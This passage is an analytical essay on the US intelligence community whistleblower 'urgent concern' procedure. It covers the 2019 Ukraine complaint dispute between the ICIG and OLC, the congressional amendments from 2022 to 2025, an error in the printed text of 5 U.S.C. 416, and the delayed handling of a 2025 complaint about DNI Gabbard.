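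OLC did not decide whether Trump's request would have broken campaign-finance law. In a footnote, it mentioned the allegation that White House officials had misused a computer system to hide the transcript, but did not analyse it because Atkinson had not relied on it. In another footnote, OLC said Atkinson had not explained his suggestion that the suspension of aid to Ukraine might involve the intelligence budget. Neither footnote appears in the unclassified version, so its first readers could not tell that OLC had left part of the complaint unexamined. The full text came out on September 26, the day Maguire testified.

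### The inspectors general's reply

Atkinson argued first from the DNI's responsibilities. The Cipher Brief's *Atkinson's Dogged Push for Transparency* quotes his August letter to Maguire, which said the DNI has authority to run programmes "related to potential foreign interference in a United States election". He pointed to a 2018 executive order that requires the DNI to report on any such interference within 45 days of a federal election. He also warned that an official who sought foreign help in an election could face serious counterintelligence risks from foreign intelligence services that knew about the request. The Cipher Brief describes the danger as blackmail.

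Atkinson, the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, set out his objections to OLC's opinion in a September 17 letter to Steven Engel, who headed the office. He sent the House committee a shorter statement the same day. He wrote that the complaint related to one of the DNI's most important responsibilities to the American people.

Atkinson also relied on the word "shall". In the November 2019 text of the Legal Information Institute's *50 U.S. Code § 3033*, the DNI "shall" forward the ICIG's transmittal. Atkinson had found that the complaint met the definition of an urgent concern and appeared credible, so in his view Maguire had to send it. Schiff (2019) went further and told Maguire that he had to forward every whistleblower transmittal from the ICIG.

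Other inspectors general sided with Atkinson. On October 22, Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, and Allison Lerner of the National Science Foundation wrote to Engel as leaders of the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, to which federal inspectors general belong. Roughly 70 inspectors general signed the letter, according to The Washington Times (2019). They called OLC's opinion "wrong as a matter of law and policy" and asked Engel to withdraw or modify it.

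The signatories argued that a DNI responsible for dealing with election interference must also be able to examine its cause. They also argued, Euronews (2019) reported, that the alleged misuse of a highly classified system to hide the transcript might itself be an urgent concern, a point Atkinson had not made. Above all, they objected to anyone in the executive branch overruling the ICIG. They warned of a "chilling effect" in which fewer employees would come forward because they expected officials to second-guess an inspector general and block their complaints (quoted in Government Executive, *IGs Unite Against Justice Legal Opinion*, 2019).

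That prediction is plausible, and it came from people who handle such complaints, although they also had an interest in defending their own authority. It is a better argument about what the law should be than about what Congress had enacted. Engel made this point in his October 25 reply (Office of Legal Counsel, 2019), writing that his office "is not an actor on the policy stage".

### What the words cover

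OLC had the better reading of the definition. An urgent concern must relate to the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity, and a subject can be important to the DNI without meeting that test. The intelligence agencies collect and analyse information about foreign governments that interfere in elections, but the complainant did not allege anything wrong with that work. As Engel pointed out, if an interest in the subject were enough, an employee could report almost any foreign threat as an urgent concern. Congress's findings in the 1998 Act also refer to wrongdoing "within the Intelligence Community".

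Engel went too far in calling his conclusion the plain meaning of the statute. "Relating to" can be read broadly, and the definition doesn't specify who must have caused the problem. Atkinson came closest to connecting the call with the agencies' work when he warned about counterintelligence risks. But he was describing a danger to national security in general, and he needed to identify an intelligence activity that had gone wrong.

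The allegation about the transcript was more promising, because it concerned a system for intelligence material. But a directorate of the National Security Council ran that system, and the council is part of the White House. Engel wrote that nobody had identified a rule against using the system this way. He also cited Maguire's testimony that what White House lawyers did with transcripts was outside the DNI's authority. Those are good answers to the argument the inspectors general made, but Atkinson might have developed one they don't answer if he had investigated the allegation in August.

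Filing under section 8H, which sets the procedure for most other inspectors general, would probably not have helped. Its definition of an urgent concern does not mention the DNI's authority, but it still requires the problem to relate to an intelligence activity.

### Who decides whether a complaint qualifies

The inspectors general had a stronger argument when they objected to Maguire rejecting the complaint after Atkinson had accepted it. They claimed that Congress had specifically given the ICIG the decision about what counts as an urgent concern. Engel replied that Congress had expressly given the ICIG only the decision whether a complaint "appears credible", and he was right about the text. He reasoned that any official with a duty under a statute must first check whether the statute applies. On his reading, the ICIG would check that a complaint met the definition of an urgent concern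 before sending it, and the DNI would check again on receipt.

The rest of the procedure fits that reading badly. The DNI's duty begins on receipt of the ICIG's transmittal, and the DNI may attach comments, which can be used to argue that a complaint does not qualify. Congress provided no step for returning the complaint to the ICIG or explaining a refusal to the committees. But when the DNI stops an ICIG investigation, the law requires a vital national security reason and an explanation to the committees. It would be strange for Congress to impose those conditions on an express power to stop an investigation, yet imply an unconditional power to stop a complaint. The House committee had also removed an express withholding power from the bill that became the 1998 Act.

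Eight former inspectors general made a similar argument in an *Open Letter to Congress* on October 4 (D'Alessandro, Brenner, Bromwich and colleagues, 2019). They wrote that the agency head receives a complaint first as a "courtesy", not to judge whether the committees should have it. This slightly understates the agency head's role, since the law also lets the head add comments, but it is closer to the text than a reading that gives the head a veto.

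The consequences of a mistake also favor letting the ICIG decide. If the ICIG wrongly accepts a complaint, the intelligence committees, which already handle the government's secrets, receive something outside the procedure, together with the DNI's objection. If the DNI wrongly rejects a complaint, the committees may never learn that it existed, and no court can review the decision. The DNI may also be the person accused. OLC's approach would be useful if an inspector general began sending Congress complaints that were plainly not urgent concerns, but the DNI could point that out in a one-sentence comment.

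Engel answered that the ICIG can always tell the committees about a disagreement with the DNI. Atkinson had done so, and Engel credited that notice with starting the negotiations that led Trump to release the complaint. But Atkinson could not tell the committees even the general subject without Maguire's permission, and a committee in that position has to negotiate for a document without knowing what is in it.

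Atkinson and Maguire both considered themselves bound by OLC's opinion, so the Justice Department decided what counted as an urgent concern, although Congress had not clearly given that decision to anyone. The department's head, William Barr, was mentioned in the complaint. *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*, a fact sheet from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), argues that Congress had always meant inspectors general to decide. The Act's structure supports that view, but its wording was not explicit until Congress amended it in response to the opinion.

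### Whether the president may withhold a complaint regardless

Even if a complaint meets the definition of an urgent concern and the ICIG is the right person to decide that, the president may still claim a constitutional power to keep it from Congress. OLC noted this possibility in its opinion but did not need to consider it, because it had already found no duty to forward the complaint.

In its letter of September 13, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2019) argued that the law left the DNI free to review complaints and withhold confidential executive branch information. It added that letting complainants decide for themselves to go to the committees would raise "serious constitutional questions". The executive branch had held this position since the 1990s, under both parties. The office also quoted a warning that the Obama administration sent the Senate committee in 2010,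 when Congress was creating the ICIG's office. The administration wrote that the bill would be unconstitutional if it let employees decide for themselves to disclose classified information to Congress. It promised to interpret the new law in line with Clinton's 1998 signing statement.

In his written statement for the September 26 hearing, Maguire (2019) treated privilege as "an even more fundamental issue" than whether the complaint met the definition of an urgent concern, and he discussed it first.

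No court has decided how far this power extends. The executive's claim was stronger here than it would be for most whistleblower complaints, because presidents since Washington have withheld diplomatic communications from Congress. OLC cited a 1996 opinion in which Janet Reno, Clinton's attorney general, described that history and defended the practice. Congress also had a strong claim, because the complaint alleged that the president had abused his office and possibly broken the law.

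But Trump never asserted executive privilege over the complaint. The chance that he would assert it could justify a short delay while he decided, and perhaps the removal of passages about what he had said to Zelensky. It could not easily justify withholding the whole complaint, which also described what Giuliani, a private lawyer, had been doing in Ukraine.

### Earlier practice

The Act did not forbid Maguire from forwarding a complaint that fell outside the definition of an urgent concern. OLC had concluded only that he was not required to forward it. The DNI's office wrote that he lacked authority to send this complaint, but it based that claim on the president's interest in confidential communications rather than on the Act.

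Atkinson, the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (ICIG), wrote to the House committee on September 9 that earlier DNIs had sent Congress complaints that his office found did not qualify. Each time, the DNI had directed the office to include that finding. Maguire confirmed at the hearing that all the earlier complaints went to the committees whether or not they met the definition of an urgent concern (CNN, *Acting Intel Chief Testifies About Whistleblower Complaint*, 2019). Representative André Carson, a Democrat, put it to him that these included complaints the ICIG had not found credible, according to CNN's transcript of the next half hour.

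Maguire said the earlier complaints had all concerned people in organisations under the DNI's authority. His office's lawyers likewise called the new complaint "different in kind". The distinction is real and is a fair reason to seek legal advice. The past practice of transmitting complaints also did not create a legal duty, because the DNI had approved each transmission and could presumably have refused.

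Still, the practice makes it harder to defend what Maguire did with OLC's answer. Earlier DNIs had let the committees see complaints even when the ICIG thought they did not qualify, but Maguire withheld one that the ICIG thought qualified. It was the first complaint kept from Congress because of the definition, and it was about the president.

### What the definition meant for reprisal

OLC's reading also left the complainant's protection in doubt. The ICIG's statute forbids reprisal against employees who complain about "an activity within the authorities and responsibilities" of the DNI. If Trump's call was outside the DNI's authority, a manager might argue that this ban did not apply. Atkinson, who had raised this danger with the House committee, also asked the Justice Department whether the complainant was still protected.

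Engel answered that OLC had not interpreted any of the laws against reprisal, and that at least two other laws might apply. The law that Congress passed in 2014 protects lawful disclosures to the ICIG about any violation of federal law, and the Inspector General Act of 1978 protects complaints to inspectors general unless the employee knows they are false or doesn't care whether they are true. This was a reasonable answer about the complainant's job, but it did not address the complainant's access to Congress. Reprisal is an urgent concern only when it punishes someone for reporting an urgent concern. On OLC's reading, if managers had demoted this complainant for reporting the call, the complainant could not have used the procedure to tell the committees about the demotion.

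### The objection that the complaint was second-hand

Republicans also objected that the complainant had not heard the call, an objection that did not depend on the definition of an urgent concern. McCarthy and colleagues pointed out in their letter to Atkinson that his office seemed to require first-hand knowledge. In its May 2018 form, under the heading "FIRST-HAND INFORMATION REQUIRED", the office explained that it could not find a complaint credible without reliable, first-hand information, and that something a colleague had told the employee was not enough. A new form on the office's website, marked August 2019, no longer had this passage. The file's properties suggested that it was created at 4:25 pm on September 24, four weeks after Atkinson sent the complaint to Maguire. The Republicans asked who had made the change and why.

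The statute contains no such requirement. An employee may report "a complaint or information", and the ICIG must decide whether it appears credible.

Atkinson's office replied the same day in the Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Statement on Processing of Whistleblower Complaints* (2019). The complainant had filed on the old form, so the new one could not have made the complaint possible. The complainant had ticked two boxes, one for personal or direct knowledge of events or records and another for information from other employees. The old form had come into use five days before Atkinson started work, and since then the office had not rejected any filing for lack of first-hand knowledge. The office said it had been reviewing its forms as part of setting up a new centre for whistleblower complaints, but acknowledged that press inquiries about this complaint had also influenced the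 change. The new forms do not require first-hand knowledge.

This refutes the suspicion that Atkinson changed the rules to let the complaint in, but it answers the question of credibility less fully. In its statement, the office stressed that an employee does not need first-hand knowledge to file, while the old guidance was mainly about what the office needed before it could vouch for a complaint to Congress. An inspector general could sensibly accept a second-hand complaint and still want direct evidence before calling it credible. On that point, the office said that the complainant had direct knowledge of some of the alleged conduct and that its review had found other supporting information.

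Some of that information became public in April 2026, when Gabbard, then the DNI, released records of the review. The House Intelligence Committee released transcripts of Atkinson's closed testimony the same day (*Chairman Crawford Releases Transcripts from 2019 Hearings with Former ICIG Michael Atkinson*, 2026). According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used By Congress To Impeach President Trump* (2026), Atkinson's office interviewed only four people: the complainant, a colleague who had been one of the complainant's sources, and two character references. None had first-hand knowledge of the call. The colleague spoke of having to "read between the lines" of what people were saying.

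Gabbard concluded that Atkinson's claim to have supporting information was false. The records, which her office quotes in fragments, do not establish that. They suggest that his support for the central allegation was also second-hand, and so weaker than readers of his 2019 letter might have assumed. But he had not told Maguire that it was first-hand, and a second person's account can support a complaint without proving it. Atkinson told the House committee in 2019 that he had not investigated whether all the alleged actions took place. Fox News noted in its report on Gabbard's release that the law does not require a full investigation at this stage.

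A strict first-hand rule would also have excluded complaints that an inspector general is well placed to check. An employee may learn from a colleague that a programme is breaking the law and know which records would prove it, but lack permission to open them. The ICIG can question the colleague and obtain the records. The statute lets the ICIG give second-hand evidence little weight, but gives it no authority to refuse a complaint merely because it is second-hand.

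## 2020 to 2025: Congress rewrites the law

After the Ukraine complaint, according to DeVine's legislative history, members of Congress asked whether complainants had a right to anonymity, whether the law was clear about how to approach Congress, whether the various statutes were consistent, and who had the final say on what counts as an urgent concern. Between March 2022 and December 2024, Congress amended the procedure three times through the annual law that authorises intelligence spending. The amendments dealt most directly with who has the final say.

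The inspectors general had also been working on consistency. In March 2021 the ICIG's office issued a report on harmonising whistleblower procedures across the intelligence community, and DeVine refers readers to it on the effort to align the statutes' wording. The amendments brought the definitions of "urgent concern" much closer together, but some differences remain.

### The act for 2022: who decides

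Section 502 of the act for fiscal year 2022, which became law on March 15, 2022, added one sentence to each version of the procedure. It gives the inspector general who receives a complaint "sole authority" within the executive branch to determine whether it is a matter of urgent concern. In 2019 Maguire, on OLC's advice, had rejected a complaint that Atkinson had accepted. A DNI who thinks the inspector general has misread the definition can now say so in the comments to the committees but cannot reject the complaint for that reason.

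The opening words limit the inspector general's authority to the executive branch, so the intelligence committees can still judge a complaint for themselves and request one that an inspector general has rejected.

The same sentence can also hurt a complainant, because nobody else in the executive branch can overrule an inspector general who decides that a complaint is not an urgent concern. DeVine reads the 1998 Act as letting the complainant reach the committees even then, because Congress wanted to hear about wrongdoing whether or not it met the definition of an urgent concern. Congress's findings support his account of its purpose, but the text allows direct contact only if the inspector general does not find the complaint credible or does not send it accurately to the agency head. A complainant could reasonably argue that an inspector general who rejects a complaint under the definition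 and sends nothing has failed to transmit it, but no court can confirm that reading.

### The act for 2023: what qualifies

Nine months later, in section 6609 of the act for fiscal year 2023, Congress changed the broadest kind of urgent concern. The ICIG's statute had covered only intelligence activities that fell under the DNI's authority and involved classified information. Congress struck both conditions, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. The statute now covers intelligence activities anywhere in the federal government, but the problem must be "a matter of national security", and policy disagreements still do not count. Congress also removed the classified-information requirement from section 8H, which had never mentioned the DNI's authority.

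An employee can therefore use the procedure to report a serious problem that appears only in unclassified records, such as emails suggesting that officials rigged a contract for satellite images. This matters because the general whistleblower law excludes staff of the main intelligence agencies even when their evidence is unclassified.

Congress did not define "a matter of national security", and the phrase may exclude some complaints that used to qualify. Suppose employees at the NSA pad their timesheets on a classified project. Under the old wording, the main issue was whether the fraud was serious enough. Now the inspector general must also decide whether it is a national security matter.

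Congress kept the requirement that the problem relate to the funding, administration or operation of an "intelligence activity", so DeVine goes too far in describing the change as opening the ICIG's procedure to activities important to national security generally. OLC had relied on that requirement as well as on the DNI's authority, and Congress removed only the basis for the argument about the DNI's authority.

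The DNI's authority still limits other parts of the ICIG's statute. The ICIG may investigate programmes within that authority, and the statute's ban on reprisal protects people who complain about activities within it. An employee could now report something that the ICIG accepts as an urgent concern but may not be able to investigate, and the ban may not protect that employee. The 2014 law against reprisal is broader and would often protect the employee where that ban does not.

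### Protection for the inspector general

The defence law that contained the act for 2023 also made it harder to put an inspector general on leave before removal. Trump had put Atkinson on leave as soon as he announced the removal, so the 30-day notice period gave Atkinson no more time in the job. Under the current text, the president may put the ICIG on leave during the notice period only after determining that the ICIG's presence at work poses a threat listed in another statute, and must report that determination to the intelligence committees.

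The notice of removal must now contain a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons". A statement that the president has lost confidence would be hard to defend as detailed or specific. But the committees still cannot stop the removal.

Congress also restricted who can serve as acting inspector general. The ICIG's senior deputy normally takes the job. The president may choose someone else only from the staff of an inspector general's office, and must give the committees 30 days' notice with reasons. A president can therefore no longer fill the vacancy temporarily with a political aide from outside those offices.

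### The act for 2025: former staff, written complaints and a new starting date

The act for fiscal year 2025 became law on December 23, 2024. Section 6701 extended the procedure to former employees, provided that the complaint "arises from or relates to the period" when they worked there. An agency can no longer take away someone's access to the procedure by dismissing them before they file. But a retired analyst who hears from old colleagues about a programme that began after she left would probably not qualify. Section 8H also names former contractors, while the ICIG's version mentions only former employees.

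Complaints must now be in writing, and the inspector general must give the employee reasonable help in writing them. If a written complaint is not feasible, the inspector general must write down what the employee says and treat that record as a written submission. Both sides then have a fixed text to compare with whatever reaches Congress.

Section 6701 also changed when the inspector general's 14 days begin. They used to run from receipt of the complaint, but now run from the date on which the employee "confirms to the Inspector General" the intent to report it to Congress. Congress rewrote the rest of that provision at the same time but did not settle whether complaints that the inspector general does not find credible should also go forward.

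Section 6702 deals with people who learn secrets they were never cleared to know. Suppose a technician repairing a server opens a file about a restricted programme and sees evidence of a crime. Describing the file to an inspector general might itself once have been an offence. The law now treats that disclosure as authorised if the technician follows the applicable security procedures, and it does not violate a nondisclosure agreement, the classification rules or the criminal law on communications intelligence. The protection does not cover a conversation with a lawyer or a member of Congress.

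Congress created a drafting error when it added this rule. The ICIG's definition of an urgent concern includes reprisal that subsection (g)(3)(B) prohibits. In the current U.S. Code text, however, the ban on reprisal is in (g)(3)(A), and (g)(3)(B) contains the new rule on disclosures without clearance. Any sensible ICIG would still read the reference as meaning the ban, but an employee who reports reprisal should not have to depend on that reading.

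### The act for 2026

Congress passed the next intelligence authorisation as part of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. Its table of contents lists no section on whistleblowers or urgent concerns, and the ICIG's procedure as printed in April 2026 still has the 2024 wording. The closest provision, on biased analysis, requires training for analysts on how to report a lack of objectivity or political pressure on their work. It also requires the yearly report on such incidents to list the intelligence products that people have complained about to an ombudsman. This may help an analyst whose complaint an inspector general would dismiss as a difference of opinion, but it is separate from the urgent concern procedure.

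Congress had not enacted an intelligence authorisation for fiscal year 2027 by November 23, 2026, the latest date in the National Archives' *Public Laws* list.

### Why the printed statute is out of date

Section 8H is now section 416 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, but the definition of an urgent concern printed there is wrong. The printed text still requires "an intelligence activity involving classified information" and omits the sentence giving inspectors general sole authority.

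The mistake arose on December 27, 2022, when Congress repealed the Inspector General Act of 1978 and re-enacted it as a chapter of Title 5. The drafters had used the Act as it stood on October 19, 2021. Congress had since amended section 8H of the old Act twice, most recently on December 23, 2022.

Those amendments did not lapse. Congress had provided that a law amending the old Act after the cutoff date counts as amending the new chapter, according to the *Positive Law Codification* page of the Office of the Law Revision Counsel, which maintains the Code for the House of Representatives. The office prints the two amendments in a note below section 416 under the heading "Amendments not shown in text".

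The act for 2025 made the page more confusing because it amended section 416 directly. The changes from 2024 therefore appear in the main text, while those from 2022 appear only in the note. A reader who sees the 2024 wording could reasonably assume that the whole section is current.

| | Main text of section 416 as printed | Law in force |
|---|---|---|
| Must the broadest kind of concern involve classified information? | Yes | No, but it must be a matter of national security |
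| Who decides whether a complaint is an urgent concern? | Not stated | The inspector general alone, within the executive branch |
| Can former employees complain? | Yes | Yes |
| When do the 14 days begin? | When the employee confirms the intent to report to Congress | The same |

An NSA employee with unclassified evidence might read the printed section and conclude that she cannot use the procedure. A lawyer advising an agency head might miss the sentence that takes the decision away from the agency head. Both need to read the note and apply the changes to the text themselves. The ICIG's statute does not have this problem, because its printed text includes the 2022 amendments.

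The House has twice passed a bill to correct the text. The first, H.R. 7326, reached the Senate on December 4, 2024, a month before that Congress ended, and never became law. The House passed its successor, H.R. 4465, on August 31, 2026. The new bill would add the missing words to section 416, and it says it does not change the "meaning or effect of the existing law" (Congressional Record, 2026). It had not become law by November 23. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027, the House will have to start again with a new bill.

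### The calendar under the current text

Suppose the engineer at the NSA contractor files her complaint with the NSA's inspector general on Monday, June 1, 2026, instead of in 2015. Every deadline after the first now depends on when she confirms that she wants Congress to have the complaint. In the table, every official takes the full time allowed.

| What must happen | Time limit | She confirms on June 8 | She confirms on August 3 |
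|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA's inspector general passes on the complaint | 7 days from receipt | June 8 | June 8 |
| The Defense Department's inspector general finds it credible and sends it to the agency head | 14-day period beginning on the day she confirms | June 21 | August 16 |
| The inspector general tells her | 3 days from the action | June 24 | August 19 |
| The agency head forwards it to the intelligence committees | 7 days from receipt | June 28 | August 23 |
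| The inspector general tells her | 3 days from the action | July 1 | August 26 |

If she confirms on June 8, the complaint reaches Congress on the 28th day, as it would have under the old text. If she waits until August 3 to confirm, it arrives on the 84th day without anyone having missed a deadline. The limit is still 21 days for an employee who files directly with the ICIG and confirms the same day.

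The new starting date makes sense because many people who complain to an inspector general want the problem fixed and have not thought about Congress. An office should not have to rush a credibility determination for a transmittal the employee may not want. But Congress did not define what counts as confirmation or require the inspector general to ask for it promptly. An office could treat a sentence in the original complaint as enough, or wait weeks before sending a form. A careful complainant would confirm in writing on the day of filing and keep a record of the date.

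The change also weakens the 2014 clause that lets complainants tell the intelligence committees that they have filed a complaint, with whom and when. They can share these facts without the agency head's permission or security direction, whether or not the inspector general believes them.

Under the old text, a committee could work out from the filing date when the complaint was due. Now it cannot, because the 14 days may have started much later. The clause does not mention the date of confirmation, so a cautious employee might hesitate to disclose it, though it would rarely be secret. The committee can still ask the inspector general whether the employee has confirmed, and an unexplained delay would be a reason to keep asking.

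### The 2019 complaint under today's law

If an intelligence employee filed the Ukraine complaint today and the ICIG judged it as Atkinson did, the DNI could no longer refuse to forward it on the ground that it was not an urgent concern. Congress has rejected OLC's view that the DNI may reconsider whether a complaint meets that definition after the inspector general has decided that it does.

OLC's starting point, that the procedure applies only to an urgent concern, still holds. A complaint outside that definition creates no duty to tell Congress, however credible it is. OLC's argument about the limits of the DNI's authority is much weaker, because Congress removed the reference to that authority from the definition. It also matters less that the president is not part of the intelligence community, because the definition now requires only that the activity be the federal government's.

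But a phone call in which a president asks a foreign leader for a political favour is still hard to describe as an intelligence activity, so OLC would still have the better reading of the definition on the central allegation. The allegation that White House officials hid the transcript in a system for highly sensitive material is stronger than it was in 2019, because Engel answered it partly by citing Maguire's testimony that the White House lawyers' conduct was outside the DNI's authority, a limit that would no longer matter. The complainant would still have to connect the misuse of the system with an intelligence activity.

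A different ICIG might therefore read the definition as OLC did and stop the complaint. Atkinson considered himself bound by the determination that Maguire had made on the Justice Department's advice. "Sole authority" is best read as freeing an inspector general from being bound in this way, since OLC is part of the executive branch. The department could reply that Congress let the inspector general apply the definition but not change its meaning. Congress could have avoided this argument by defining "intelligence activity" but did not.

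The amendments also leave the president's constitutional claim untouched. None of them mentions executive privilege, and a statute could not remove a power that the Constitution gives to the president alone. A DNI in Maguire's position could still ask the White House whether it wanted to assert privilege and let the deadline pass while its lawyers considered the question. But if the president never asserted privilege, the DNI could no longer fall back on the argument about the definition.

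Delivery would still depend on the DNI. In all three rounds of amendment, Congress added no penalty or court review for a missed deadline, and no clear right for the complainant to go directly to the committees when a DNI withholds a credible complaint. The committees would probably learn of a withheld complaint as they did in 2019, from an ICIG reporting an unresolved disagreement with the DNI, or from the complainant telling them it existed. They would then have to press for its contents.

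If the ICIG found the complaint not credible, the complainant would still have to wait for the DNI's security direction. There is currently no deadline for that direction, but a pending proposal would set one of seven days.

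## 2025 and 2026: the complaint about Director Gabbard and the reopening of the 2019 case

In May 2025 an intelligence employee filed a complaint with the ICIG's office about Tulsi Gabbard, who was then the DNI. The office did not find the complaint credible, so the employee could take it to the intelligence committees only after getting security direction from Gabbard. The employee asked for that direction on June 6, 2025, and still did not have it in late February 2026. The 1998 Act sets no deadline for giving that direction.

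### What the employee alleged

The complaint remains secret, and what the public knows of it comes from officials' letters, the complainant's lawyers and the press. *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026), a CNN report, summarises a letter to the committees in which Christopher Fox, the current ICIG, outlined two allegations. The first was that someone had restricted a highly classified intelligence report "for political purposes". The second was that an intelligence agency's lawyer had failed to tell the Justice Department about a possible crime. Bertrand did not identify the agency, but the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday (2026), wrote that the second allegation concerned Gabbard's own legal office.

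The intelligence report came from an NSA intercept of a phone call between two foreign nationals. They discussed a person close to President Trump, according to CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals*. An intelligence official told CBS that analysts could not tell whether the two were gossiping or deliberately spreading misinformation. Andrew Bakaj, the complainant's lawyer, said that Gabbard took a paper copy to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and told the NSA to send the details only to her instead of distributing a report more widely. Bakaj also represented the Ukraine complainant in 2019.

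A DNI may limit who reads sensitive intelligence and may brief the White House about it. The first allegation therefore depends on Gabbard's motive, which an employee outside her office would find hard to prove.

### Johnson's findings in June 2025

Tamara Johnson, a career official, was acting ICIG when the complaint arrived. She decided that the allegations, if true, would amount to an urgent concern. She finished her review on June 4 and wrote to the complainant two days later that her office "could not determine if the allegations appear credible", as quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Gabbard’s office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint* (2026).

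A complainant can go directly to the committees when an inspector general does not find the complaint credible, so an undecided finding has the same effect as a rejection. The complainant took this path at once, giving notice on June 6 and asking for security direction, according to a chronology that Whistleblower Aid (2026), the nonprofit where Bakaj works, wrote for Gabbard's lawyers. Johnson's acting counsel passed the request to Gabbard's acting general counsel the same day.

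In a supplementary memorandum on June 9, Johnson cited new evidence and now found that the first allegation did not appear credible. She still could not assess the second. Fox later agreed with her about the first, writing that the complainant "offered no evidence beyond his/her own speculation" about why Gabbard had limited distribution, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*. That is a fair criticism of an allegation about motive, but Johnson's office closed the complaint in June without investigating further, so nobody established Gabbard's motive or resolved the second allegation.

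The complainant may not have known about the second memorandum. AlterNet's *New whistleblower alleges 'grave damage to national security' from Tulsi Gabbard*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that Bakaj had never heard of any credibility finding. In a letter of February 3, 2026, Whistleblower Aid (2026) mentioned only the inconclusive result Johnson sent on June 6. If Johnson's office did not tell the complainant about the later finding, it did not meet its duty to report each action within three days.

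Johnson was under some pressure at the time. Lynch (2025), a Democrat on the House oversight committee, wrote to her on June 5 about a "senior advisor" whom the DNI's office had placed with her staff. The council of federal inspectors general had warned the committee that the appointment created "significant independence issues". Lynch wrote after Johnson had finished her review and before she changed her mind, but no public evidence connects the adviser with her findings. Greenblatt (2026), a former chair of the inspectors general's council, wrote in *Statement on National Security Agency Whistleblower Matter* that Johnson was "above reproach" in her commitment to nonpartisan oversight, though he said he did not know the facts of this case.

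### Eight months without security direction

Fox, who took over as ICIG in mid-October, told the committees that his office had asked Gabbard's office for security direction "at least monthly" from June on. Gabbard's general counsel told him that "complexity in the classification" had contributed to the delay.

On November 21 Bakaj wrote to Gabbard's office to renew the request, and sent a copy to Congress. NBC News' *Tulsi Gabbard accused of trying to 'bury' whistleblower complaint* cites two people who said the intelligence committees first learned of the complaint from this letter. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, said in February that the Gang of Eight had negotiated with Gabbard for six months. The two accounts can't both be right, because legislators saw the complaint only about ten weeks after the letter.

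Fox met Gabbard on December 4. She told him that her former acting general counsel had never informed her of the request and that the ICIG's office had not sent her one. She promised to give the direction "as soon as practicable". Her explanation is possible, since the June request went to her lawyer, but it is harder to see how she could have been unaware of Bakaj's letter, which had reached her office less than two weeks before the meeting.

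Even if Gabbard knew nothing until December 4, she took another 57 days, until January 30, 2026, to approve a way of showing the complaint to Congress. By then 238 days had passed since the complainant's request. Fox blamed the complicated classification, changes of staff and a 43-day government shutdown that began in October. The shutdown explains only part of the delay, because the request was already almost four months old when the shutdown began. Former intelligence officials told NBC that agencies usually settle such security questions in days or weeks.

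The Wall Street Journal made the complaint public on Monday, February 2. Gabbard's press secretary, Olivia Coleman, denied any delay but said the number of classified details had made the review "substantially more difficult" (Klepper (2026), in *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions*).

### What the Gang of Eight saw

That week Fox's staff hand-delivered copies of the complaint to the Gang of Eight. The members could read the copies but could not keep them or take notes. Officials had redacted much of the text. Fox defended the restrictions by calling the underlying intelligence the "most sensitive to date" in any urgent concern complaint his office had received. He wrote that officials would ordinarily brief the eight on such material only orally.

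The 1998 Act provides for direct contact with the intelligence committees, but Gabbard had instead approved a delivery by the ICIG to a smaller group, and the complainant still had no security direction. Whistleblower Aid (2026) told the committees this on February 9. The complainant's lawyers then threatened to sue, though a suit would have had to overcome the Act's bar on judicial review. In a letter quoted by The Daily Beast, they explained that their client wanted to meet the committees with a lawyer present. Gabbard's general counsel, meanwhile, warned Bakaj that he could face criminal liability if he briefed Congress himself, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday.

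### Gabbard, Fox and the committee leaders

On February 7, Gabbard called it "a blatant lie" that she had hidden the complaint in a safe, according to the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*. She wrote that the inspector general had kept it in a safe because of its classification and that she had first seen it two weeks earlier. She also blamed the complainant for including highly sensitive intelligence when a reference to the intelligence report would have been enough.

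She had a point about the drafting, since a complaint that only identified the report might have needed much less protection. But security direction is meant to tell a complainant how to discuss even a very sensitive document in a secure room, and the DNI's office could have given that direction in June.

Warner said the law had required Gabbard to send the complaint within 21 days. Gabbard replied that the limit applies only when an inspector general finds a complaint both urgent and credible. The ICIG's office follows her reading today, but Warner could cite the statute's literal wording and the practice of DNIs before 2019. The law is unclear enough that neither was plainly wrong about the deadline. Gabbard's defence does not explain why the complainant did not receive security direction, which the procedure requires precisely when a complaint has not been found credible.

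Fox thought Johnson had been wrong about urgency as well. He wrote that "if the same or similar matter came before me today," he would "likely" find that it was not an urgent concern. He still sent the complaint forward out of respect for her decision, according to another Associated Press story in Newsday (2026). CBS reported that one of his reasons for doubting its urgency was that the office had closed the complaint in June and taken no further steps. That is a weak argument, because an office's decision to stop work is little evidence of whether the alleged conduct meets the legal definition of an urgent concern. He could have argued more convincingly that choosing who reads an intelligence report is part of a DNI's job, and that an employee who disagrees with the choice has only a difference of opinion. Johnson's view is also defensible, because hiding intelligence to protect a president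 politically would be a serious abuse.

The Republican chairmen of both committees rejected the complaint after reading the redacted copy. Senator Tom Cotton called it "not credible" and said it looked like another attempt by the president's critics to undermine his policies. Representative Rick Crawford said he agreed with Fox and with Johnson, whom he described as a "Biden-era" official. Both chairmen went further than Johnson, who had rejected one allegation and could not decide on the other. Warner said the redactions were so heavy that he could not judge the complaint's credibility.

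### Executive privilege over the intelligence report

Members of the Gang of Eight then asked for the intelligence report itself. Gabbard's office told them it could not provide an unredacted copy "due to the assertion of executive privilege". The Independent, citing Fox's letter, reported that the White House had already reviewed the complaint for a possible claim of privilege.

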